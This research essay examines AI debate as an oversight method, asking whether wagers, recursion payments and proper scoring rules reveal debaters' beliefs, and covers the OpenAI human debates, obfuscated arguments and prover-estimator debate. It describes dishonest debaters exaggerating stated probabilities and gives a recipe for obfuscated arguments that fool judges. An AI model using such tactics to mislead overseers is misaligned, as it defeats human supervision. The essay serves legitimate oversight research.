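# Wagers, stakes and proper scoring rules as ways of learning what AI debaters believe

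## What a bet or a scored probability could show about a debater

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge reads the transcript and picks a winner, who gets a reward. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can reach the right answer to a question they could not have answered alone. But a debater is rewarded for winning, so it may argue for something it doesn't believe. Some researchers have therefore proposed having debaters give up some reward to press a point, stake reward on an outcome, or state a probability and receive a reward that depends on what turns out to be true. These mechanisms draw on a century of work that treats bets as measurements of belief. Their value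 for AI debate depends on how much anyone can infer from a debater's willingness to bet.

### What debaters earn their reward for

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum. In one example, the agents are asked where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange allows a judge who had never thought about passports to decide.

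The debate proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Even where the claim holds, a debater tells the truth only because a lie would lose the debate.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) present a formal model that separates winning a debate from giving a true answer. The debaters' payoffs depend on the finished dialogue and the result of one check that the judge can run. A separate function measures how far the winning answer is from the truth, but it is not part of either debater's payoff. They note that a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer to a question like which of two immigration policies is better for society.

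*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people debated questions about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's assigned side, so it depended on the judge's conclusion and not on which answer was correct. If the judge finishes at 80% for answer A, the debater for A scores −0.32 and the debater for B scores −2.32, even if B is correct. Before the penalty, the judge scores −0.32 if A is correct and −2.32 if B is. The arrangement did help judges, who were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

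Training with AI judges follows the same pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another copy criticises the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solver wins. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but did not use it to set the debaters' rewards, because debate is meant for questions without one.

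Debate can still produce good verdicts when the debaters are not sincere. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, under instructions to keep to a consistent line, so one copy was always defending a false statement. A reader therefore could not tell which statement the model itself thought true by looking at which one it defended.

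*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposed a way to measure how much more a protocol rewards arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If a judge ends up giving probability 0.8 to the true answer when a debater argues for it, and 0.6 to the false answer when the debater argues for that instead, the advantage of truth is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This measures the debater's incentive to pick the true side, which applies only if it knows which side is true and is free to choose. Irving and colleagues left debaters free to choose in the original debate proposal. They also suggested that debaters could be required to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it. A stated confidence is closer to what a supervisor would want to know,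 but the protocol still needs a way to keep it honest.

### Belief as a betting rate

The idea that a bet can measure belief goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the statistician Bruno de Finetti in the following decade. Ramsey wanted to measure belief as a basis of action, and de Finetti went further and defined a person's probability for an event as a rate of exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains this with a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Under this definition, a person's degree of belief in the event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet, so someone who would do either at 0.7 has a degree of belief of 0.7.

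The definition assumes exactly one such price, but people may refuse to bet, or may quote a lower price for buying than for selling. Where the prices exist, there is a well-known argument that they should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone prices bets on two events that cannot both happen at 0.3 each, and prices a bet on "one or the other" at only 0.5. An opponent sells this person the two separate bets for 0.6 in total and buys the combined bet from them for 0.5. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 0.1. Philosophers call such a set of trades a Dutch book.

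For an AI debater, belief will mean the probability it gives a claim, as shown by stable behaviour across roles and payoffs. The simplest test offers it a bet at fixed terms. Say the debater wins b if the claim is true and loses s if it is false, and gives the claim probability p. Its expected gain is pb − (1 − p)s. A risk-neutral agent, meaning one that values a gamble at exactly its expected payoff, accepts only when this is positive, which happens when

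p > s/(s + b).

Suppose a debater says a piece of software contains a particular flaw, and is offered a bet that wins 10 points if the flaw is there and loses its stake of 30 points if it is not. The debater can expect to gain from the bet only if it puts the probability of the flaw above 30/40, or 0.75. At a probability of 0.9, it expects to gain 6 points and should accept. At 0.6, it expects to lose 6 points and should decline, even though it thinks the flaw is more likely there than not.

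Accepting a bet sets a lower bound on the probability a debater gives to winning it, and refusing one sets an upper bound. If a debater risks 30 to win 10 but won't risk 90 to win 10 on the same claim, it puts that probability between 0.75 and 0.9. More offers would narrow the range.

### Paying for a stated probability

A scoring rule gets the debater's probability in one step. The debater reports a probability r and receives a payment that depends on r and on what turns out to be true. The rule is *proper* if the debater maximizes its expected payment by reporting the probability it believes, and *strictly proper* if no other report does equally well.

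The payment rule needs some care, because the obvious one rewards a debater for overstating its confidence. Suppose a debater reports a probability r and receives r if the claim is true and 1 − r if it is false. If its actual belief is 0.7, it expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which rises with r, so its best report is 1. The same is true for any belief above one half.

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, was trying to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations in this sort of way. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed adding up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. For a yes-or-no claim the modern version is (y − r)², where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This is a penalty, so low scores are good. (Brier's original counted the "yes" and "no" gaps separately, which makes its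 worst value 2 instead of 1.) Some authors minimise penalties and others maximise rewards, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn their readers. For a debater that seeks reward, the convenient form is 1 − (y − r)². The proof that it is proper takes two lines:

Expected reward = 1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

Derivative with respect to r = 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 2(p − r)

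The derivative is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the best report is r = p. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report scores 0.79 on average, a report of 0.9 scores 0.75 and a report of 1 scores 0.70. A misstatement lowers the average score by (p − r)², so being off by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01.

The log score is log r if the claim is true and log(1 − r) if it is false. Its expected value has derivative (p − r)/(r(1 − r)) with respect to r, so it too peaks at r = p. The two rules differ most near certainty. The largest possible penalty under the Brier score is 1. With natural logarithms, the log score for a false claim is −4.6 if the report is 0.99, −6.9 if it is 0.999, and minus infinity if it is 1.

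A scored report amounts to a schedule of small bets, so doubts about reading belief from bets also apply to scored reports. Suppose a debater is offered tickets that each pay 1 if a claim is true, with one ticket at every price between 0 and 1, and its report r is an instruction to buy every ticket priced below r. The debater gains r − r²/2 if the claim is true and loses r²/2 if it is false. Doubling those amounts gives the Brier reward, apart from a constant that the report cannot change. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) presents a more general result for yes-or-no forecasts, which is that under mild conditions any proper score is a weighted collection of simple accept-or-decline decisions. The Brier score weights all the prices equally, while the log score puts much more weight on prices close to 0 and 1.

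A proper score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones, which a check on calibration alone cannot do. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts for a period when it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which told wet days from dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19. A debater that hid its knowledge by stating base rates could also look well calibrated, but it would earn less reward under a proper score.

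### Debating, staking and reporting

A debater might agree to debate, stake an amount it chooses, or report a probability that will be scored, and these three acts are easy to confuse.

A debater that agrees to argue for a claim puts reward at risk on the verdict. Often, though, the experimenter assigns the side, as Michael and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did. A debater that can choose should take the side it is more likely to win with, so its choice reflects its view of the judge as well as of the claim.

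A risk-neutral debater betting at fixed odds does best to stake the maximum if each unit has a positive expected gain, and nothing if the expected gain is negative. A large stake therefore doesn't show that such a debater has a strong conviction, though people naturally read it that way. A debater with a belief of 0.76 and a debater with a belief of 0.99 would both stake the maximum on the software bet above.

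A scored report is a probability the debater picks, and it need not match the side the debater argues. A debater could argue that the flaw exists, because that is its assignment, and report a probability of 0.2 for the same claim. This would be consistent if one reward depended on the verdict and a separate one on an inspection of the code. Debate rules that use stakes combine arguing and reporting in various ways, so it matters which of the two a piece of evidence is about.

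### The inference and its premises

When a debater accepts a bet that risks s to win b, the conclusion to draw is that its belief in the claim exceeds s/(s + b). Risking 30 to win 10 would show a belief above 0.75. Risking 1 to win 9 would show only a belief above 0.1, and a debater could accept that bet while thinking the claim probably false, so acceptance does not always show that the debater believes the claim. Inferring that its belief exceeds s/(s + b) from its acceptance requires six premises.

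1. **The observer knows the debater's risk attitude**, that is, how far it departs from valuing a gamble at its expected payoff. The formula for the threshold assumes no departure at all. Winning a dollar means more to a pauper than to Bill Gates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the two might bet differently while agreeing about the odds.

2. **Neither the rival's acceptance nor competition with the rival changes the best choice.** Someone has to take the other side of a bet, and in a debate that may be an opponent who has studied the same question. The premise requires that the opponent's willingness to bet gives the debater no reason to think again, and that the debater gains nothing extra from seeing the opponent lose.

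3. **No other payoff depends on the bet.** The expected gain above contains only b and s. If accepting also impresses the judge, say, then the true sum has another term in it.

4. **Settlement tracks the truth.** Settlement is the event or procedure that decides who wins the bet, or how a report scores. If the verdict settles the bet, then p is the debater's probability of getting that verdict. Some claims may have no usable settlement: a bet on an unverifiable claim cannot elicit a probability for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*.

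5. **The debater cannot influence settlement, and training finds the intended optimum.** A debater that can bring about the result it bet on may accept for that reason alone. And the formulas describe the best policy, which a trained model may or may not have learned. Training reinforces whatever earned reward, including reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designer did not intend.

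6. **A stable belief exists apart from the role and the bet.** The argument treats p as a quantity that was there before the offer and would have been the same had the debater drawn the other side. Ramsey himself allowed that placing a bet might alter the opinion it was supposed to measure.

If all six premises hold, the debater's acceptance shows that its expected gain was positive, so p was above the threshold. A scored report needs the same premises, which must also account for the rival wherever one debater's score affects the other's reward, but it supports the stronger conclusion that p equals r. If a premise fails, acceptance may still be evidence of something else, such as a taste for risk or confidence in winning over the judge.

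## Paying to continue a debate and scoring stated odds

Some of the earliest stakes in AI debate came from experiments with human debaters. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who knew less physics. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a worse one. A typical question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

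*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, early 2020) reports that free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the exchange away from the weak parts of the argument. The team responded with rules that narrow a debate to one small claim, and later that year added prices and scores.

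### Conceding or challenging an objection

Under the early 2020 rules, each round begins with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it. Both write a short argument at the same time, with two to four supporting claims. Each then lists objections to the other's argument and has to answer the ones it receives. A debater can concede an objection, accepting it as an amendment to its own argument, or challenge it, betting the whole debate that the objection is wrong.

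If any objections have been challenged, the debate moves to one of them for a new round about that objection alone. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate. This continues until no challenged objections remain or the debaters reach a preset limit on rounds. The judge then decides, looking mainly at the final round. The team had not worked out who should choose among several challenged objections, so it let the dishonest debater choose, which made the test harder.

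Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. Part of its argument is that 5 of them are no greater than 10, and the honest debater objects that only 4 are. The debate moves to that objection, and the dishonest debater now has to claim that there are 2 primes between 5 and 10. The honest debater objects that there is only 1, and the judge only has to notice that 7 is the sole prime in that range. The honest debater also asks its opponent to define "between" exactly, because a vague answer would let it count 5 twice.

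A challenge stakes the entire debate on one point, but it is a less reliable sign of strong belief than that suggests, because the confidence needed to make one depends on how the debate is already going. A debater should challenge an objection if it is more likely to win a round about the objection than to win after conceding it. Suppose a debater would win 90% of the time after conceding and 80% of the time in a round about the objection. It should concede, even though it thinks the objection is probably wrong.

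A debater that is losing has the opposite incentive. Barnes and colleagues describe a dishonest debater that has a 10% chance of winning and so benefits from raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. It could raise one that it expects to fail 85% of the time.

This made concessions hard for judges to interpret. When a debate ended because the debaters had conceded every objection, the team told the judge to assume that each objection would more likely than not have held up. The team was fairly sure this assumption was wrong but had no replacement. The right interpretation depends on how debaters decide what to concede, which depends partly on how they expect the judge to interpret a concession.

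### Paying to choose where the debate goes

In *Debate update*, which followed in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem with randomly selecting which debater chooses the next topic. A dishonest debater can return to the same question every time its turn comes up, and the debate then never reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to evaluate.

Their solution was the recursion payment. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to give up a small amount of their score to choose what they debate next. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose.

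Barnes explained the reasoning to Daniel Filan on his AI safety podcast, AXRP, in April 2021. The judge can't tell which of two technical arguments contains the mistake, but the debaters may know. An honest debater that has spotted a mistake can pay several times to close in on it, win the debate, and earn back everything it spent. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument can keep paying, but it will never earn back its payments because there is no mistake to find. Payments also discourage stalling. Barnes said the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that keeps producing draws is unusable.

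Suppose an argument rests on 1,024 small claims, one of them false, and each choice of topic halves the part under discussion. A debater that can tell which half contains the mistake will reach it in ten choices. If the prize is 1 and each choice costs 0.02, it spends 0.2 and ends up with 0.8. If the argument were sound, a debater that made the same ten payments would find nothing and end up with −0.2. Suppose also that the judge would toss a coin if the debate stopped right away, so stopping is worth 0.5 to each side. Then a debater should pay to continue if it can find the mistake, and stop if the argument it is attacking is sound.

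A debater that pays to choose the next topic expects to gain more than the price by doing so. At a price of 0.02, it could be raising its chance of winning from only 3% to 6%, so a small payment is weak evidence that it believes its side of the question. A higher payment would be stronger evidence, but a higher price would also drive away honest debaters that need many steps. At 0.06 per choice, the ten choices above would cost 0.6 and leave the honest debater with 0.4, less than it could expect from the coin toss.

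A refusal to pay is harder to interpret. The debater may think it has already won, or it may know that its own answer is wrong. It may also be certain that its opponent is wrong but not know where the mistake is.

The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* suggests a different penalty, which applies to arguments that fail. The judge assesses each argument as it is made. A debater earns 1 point for a convincing rebuttal, the opponent who was rebutted loses 2 points, and conceding earns nothing. Say a debater is sure that its next reply will convince the judge, but thinks there is a probability x that the opponent will then rebut it. The reply is worth 1 − 2x, so the debater should make it only if x is below one half. If the penalty were 1 point, the reply would be worth 1 − x, and the debater should make it unless a rebuttal were certain. Since a debate can end at any time, a rebuttal is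 never certain, so the debater would always have reason to reply.

The 2-point penalty makes a concession more informative, but the concession still reveals a forecast about the judge. The essay acknowledges that a debater facing a possibly dishonest opponent might reasonably give up early to avoid losing points to false but convincing rebuttals. In a note added after a discussion with a reader, the author writes that if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest from dishonest play under any scoring, and that there no longer seems to be much of an argument for abandoning zero-sum payoffs.

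### Scoring probabilities

Barnes and Christiano also changed how debaters earn points for uncertain claims. In their example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever debater gave the probability closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. A debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

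They proposed using a proper scoring rule and training debaters to maximise their expected score, not their chance of winning. The rule compares the debaters' log scores. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater leads by ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.020. If it is false, the honest debater leads by ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.298. Averaging over the two outcomes gives:

Honest debater's expected lead = 0.02 × 5.298 − 0.98 × 0.0201

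= 0.1060 − 0.0197

≈ 0.086 nats

A nat is the unit of the log score when the logarithms are natural. Over 100 such claims, the honest debater would expect to fall slightly behind on 98 and still finish about 8.6 nats ahead. Statisticians call this expected lead the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much worse one set of probabilities predicts events than the true set does.

The choice of the log score matters because under the Brier score, the honest debater's expected lead would be only (0.9999 − 0.98)², or about 0.0004. Training might not pick up such a small difference.

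Subtracting the opponent's score does not weaken the incentive to be honest, because a debater's report cannot change its opponent's score. But the reward must depend on the size of the lead. A fixed prize for the higher score would bring back the original problem, as winner-take-all contests can do more generally.

The rule also requires someone to establish whether the claim was true. Suppose the judge can only give a probability, and the debaters' scores are averages weighted by it. The honest debater then scores higher only if the judge's probability is below about 99.6%. If the judge rounds 98% up to 100%, the dishonest debater leads by 0.02.

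Separate probabilities can also hide what a debater knows. Suppose the dishonest debater's case requires two claims, A and B, to both be true. The honest debater knows that exactly one of them is false but can't tell which. If it gives each claim 50%, multiplying the two suggests a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters state each probability on the assumption that the earlier answers were right. The honest debater can then give A 50%, and give B 0% if A is true, so the probability for the whole case comes out as 0%.

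### Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

Recursion payments reward a debater for knowing where a mistake is. While testing the early rules, the OpenAI team came across a debate in which the honest side could not locate the mistake. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that, without friction, both had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one would squirt farther. Barnes and colleagues report that the honest debater was pretty sure this argument was wrong but could not point to the flaw. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show what was wrong with it.

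By the end of 2020 the team had named this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is long and fails because of a few bad steps that neither debater can locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such arguments. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". One of these has to be false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using new statements. After two rounds there are four assertions, each equally likely to be the false one. After seven rounds there are 128, and any one of them has less than a 1% chance of being false.

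Barnes and Christiano also describe a simpler case involving RSA-2048, a huge number known to have prime factors that nobody can find. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. The honest debater knows one of these claims must be wrong, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a proof that factors exist. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart from honest ones. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can claim it contains a mistake somewhere.

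When an argument is obfuscated, a debater's refusal to pay for a challenge doesn't show that it agrees with the conclusion. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 steps. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can challenge one step, winning a prize of 1 if that step is the wrong one and nothing otherwise. Its chance of picking correctly is 1/100, so a challenge is worth 0.01, and it should refuse to pay more than that.

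At a price of 0.02, then, the honest debater refuses, just as it would if it thought the argument was sound, even though it is certain that the conclusion is false. Its refusal puts an upper bound only on the probability that a challenge will succeed. If it learned which step was wrong, it would pay anything up to 1 without having changed its opinion of the conclusion.

Lowering the price doesn't help much if judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge always recognises the bad step, but also wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. A challenge is then worth about 0.06 to the honest debater and 0.05 to a dishonest debater attacking a completely sound argument. Only a price between those two values would deter the dishonest debater without also deterring the honest one, and the designer would need to know the judge's error rate very precisely to set it.

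The honest debater could also keep challenging steps until it found the bad one. This would take about 50 attempts on average, so it should be willing to pay almost 0.02 for each. But the judge would have to check half of the argument. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone who can check that many steps could have the debaters write out their arguments in full and skip the elaborate rules.

In principle, scored probabilities can show what the honest debater believes. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and each debater gives the probability that each step is right, assuming the earlier steps are. The honest debater can start at 99%, lower its probabilities gradually, and end at 0%, which together imply that the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the dishonest debater's probabilities imply a 50% chance that every step is right, with the other 50% spread evenly over which step is wrong. Whichever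 step turns out to be wrong, the honest debater gave that result a probability of 1/100 and the dishonest debater gave it 1/200. Over the full argument, the honest debater's score is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the debate reaches only one randomly chosen step, its expected lead is at most a hundredth of that, or about 0.007 nats.

The physics debates had a similar problem. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly mapped out, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. They had no fix for obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a protocol in which the debater who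 made the argument loses if neither side can locate an error.

### What the human debates measured

The OpenAI team repeatedly ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, and changed the rules in response. It had at first planned statistical comparisons, such as whether judges did better after a debate than after reading a single explanation, but dropped these in favour of the 90% target, which was quicker to check.

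No account of this work reports how often debaters paid to choose a topic, what they paid, or whether judges did better with payments. The experimenters also knew from the start which debater had the right answer. They were testing whether the honest side could win, not whether an observer could infer a debater's beliefs from its payments.

It is also unclear how much the points mattered to the people giving them up. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people to argue the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The honest debaters would earn $30 an hour, and the team might later add prizes for dishonest wins if the rules survived the first tests. Someone on an hourly wage who gives up points to choose a topic loses no money, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would act if the points were worth something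 to them. An AI debater would be in a different position if its training rewarded its score.

The evidence for obfuscated arguments was informal too. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the team's work. They had come up with some of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them in general. She said they had not shown this robustly by experiment, or in a way that should necessarily convince anyone else, though she herself was pessimistic.

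## One debater sets a probability, the other bets against it

Recursion payments fail on obfuscated arguments because the honest debater has to say where the mistake is. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and have since corrected, shifts that burden to the other debater. One debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks its answer down into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one of those probabilities and bets that it is too high or that it is too low. If neither debater can find a mistake, the prover has no good bet to make.

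### The bets and what they pay

In the current version, from July 2026, a debate runs as follows.

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states a probability for yes. A random draw comes up yes with that probability. The prover earns an opening payment if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into a fixed number of subclaims, using a rule for combining them that both debaters accepted beforehand.
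3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A second random draw picks one combination, and the rule turns it into an outcome for the claim: 1 for true, 0 for false.
4. A prover that said "too low" earns the outcome minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the size of the round. A prover that said "too high" earns the opposite amount, and "about right" pays nothing.
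5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. After the last split, a human judge evaluates the remaining claim, and the judge's answer takes the place of the random outcome.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns, and neither of them controls the random draws.

The draw in step 3 checks whether the estimator's numbers agree with each other. Suppose it gave a claim 0.6, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.9. Over many draws the outcome averages 0.9, so a prover that said "too low" gains an average of 0.3 times the size of the round. The estimator can avoid this loss by keeping its numbers consistent. But if they are consistent and 0.6 is wrong, at least one of the subclaim probabilities must be wrong too, and the prover can follow the error down to a claim a person can check.

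The stakes also grow each round. If the debate splits claims d times, the opening payment is r^(d+1), the first bet has size r^d, and each later bet is 1/r times the one before, until the last has size 1. The reward ratio r is 1/ρ, where ρ measures how much errors can grow from subclaims to the claim they support. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever every subclaim's probability is within e of the truth, the implied probability of the main claim is within ρe of the truth.

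### A claim with two parts

Suppose a prover claims that a program gives the right output for every number, and splits this into two subclaims, one for negative numbers and one for all the others. Both subclaims must hold for the claim to be true. If the estimator is wrong by 0.1 about each subclaim, it can be wrong by as much as 0.2 about the whole claim, so ρ is 2 and r is 1/2. With a single split, the opening payment is 0.25, the first bet has size 0.5 and the last has size 1.

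Suppose the program is correct, both debaters know it, and the prover says so. An honest estimator gives every claim a probability of 1 and pays out 0.25. The estimator might instead try to reduce the opening payment by giving the program only a 0.6 probability of being correct. It must then either return to the truth on the subclaims or keep pretending, by putting a probability of 0.2 on each half being the only faulty one.

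| | Honest | Low, then honest | Low throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the program | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability for each half | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Opening payment (average) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| First bet, "too low" | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Last bet, "too low" | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Prover's average total | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Either way, the estimator loses an extra 0.10 by understating the probability. It would have gained by understating if all the rounds had been the same size. With every payment multiplied by 0.25, the last column would add up to 0.20, less than the estimator loses by being honest.

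Now suppose the program has a bug in one half, and neither debater can tell which. This is a small example of an obfuscated argument. The estimator gives the program a probability of 0 and each half 0.5. A prover that called the program correct gets no opening payment. The estimator's numbers are consistent, so the prover earns nothing on the first bet. On the last bet it can only guess, so its average gain is again 0. It would have earned 0.25 by admitting that the program was faulty, so the estimator wins without finding the bug.

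### What the theorems guarantee

The first of two main results concerns honest provers. If the prover can break a question into subclaims that it knows how to answer, and the breakdown is ρ-stable, then it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by telling the truth, whatever the estimator does. The second result limits what dishonest provers can earn. For any way the prover might play, some estimator can hold it to

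average reward ≤ (share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. In the example, a prover that is right about 70% of programs would earn at most 0.175 plus the margin, compared with 0.25 for one that is always right. This second result needs no stability, so an unstable argument can make a true answer lose but does not help a false one.

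Together the results describe the equilibrium, where the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator gives its best response. If provability and stability each fail on at most 1% of questions, and both debaters are close enough to equilibrium, the prover answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. This guarantee is an average over questions, so any single answer may still be wrong.

The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't tell, on average, which way they are off, so the estimator doesn't need to know which subclaims are true. To show that such probabilities exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely. They look for any test the prover could run that separates these probabilities from the truth, adjust the probabilities to defeat that test, and repeat. The process ends after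 a limited number of adjustments, so the finished estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover.

The estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so the factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Nobody can carry out the adjustments in practice, because each one requires the correct answers. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and training has to find one.

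### The price of stability

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, where Barnes responded. She was impressed by the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes had asked how to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look similar, and she thought the new protocol did not solve her original examples.

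Barnes saw two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, and she found it plausible that her own recipe for building them would not work for arbitrary claims. Someone might also design a protocol that shows whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Irving agreed with her assessment and added that most experiments since the OpenAI work had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes called for well-trained judges and a very high standard of reliability, rather than small gains over a baseline.

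She also thought the stability condition was strict. The 2025 version required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. This excluded any proof that needs every step to be right, since small doubts about the steps add up. Three researchers who later joined the project also found and fixed a mistake in the condition that undermined the main theorem. The corrected definition allows ρ to be greater than 1, so it no longer excludes such proofs outright.

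They still need many training debates, though. If a proof has 1,024 steps, all necessary, and is split in half ten times, then ρ is 2 and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2^11, or about 0.0005, in a game whose last bet can yield up to 1. Training would need on the order of ρ^d = 2^10 = 1,024 debates to give a useful signal, or one for every step of the proof.

If the designers set ρ lower than the argument requires, the estimator's reports become unreliable. Suppose a true claim rests on 100 necessary subclaims, there is one split, and ρ = 4. The opening payment is 1/16, or 0.0625. An estimator that knows the claim is true can give it a probability of 0, then say that exactly one subclaim is false and that all 100 are equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent, and it gives each subclaim a probability of 0.99. The prover can win only 0.01 on the last bet, so the estimator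 is about 0.05 better off for lying, and its report of 0 would be no evidence that it doubts the claim.

Brown-Cohen and Irving pointed out that arguments do better when they rest on many independent pieces of evidence, because the majority still holds when a few pieces are wrong. They left open how often people can tell whether the evidence is independent, which the judge would have to know.

Four of the six researchers behind the current version have since designed a debate that doesn't need the estimator's probabilities. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater labels each subclaim true or false. The second debater can win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors in the labels. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, using odds calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

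In their example, a claim is true if most papers in a field are correct and support it, and the first debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of the papers must be mislabeled, so a paper picked at random from that two-thirds has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being mislabeled. This corresponds to ρ = 4 and holds for any number of papers. If the first debater had instead said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, a single false label could change whether the claim is true, and the second debater might have to check all 50 to find it.

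The guarantees are stronger than before. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and on every question rather than just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking for answers can do substantially better. But the protocol gets the right answer without the probabilities that might have interested a supervisor. The second debater never has to judge whether any subclaim is true, so its choices contain no information about what it believes.

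### Whose beliefs the payments reveal

The estimator's reward is not a proper scoring rule, although its reports resemble scored probabilities. Whether the reward encourages honesty depends on what the prover knows.

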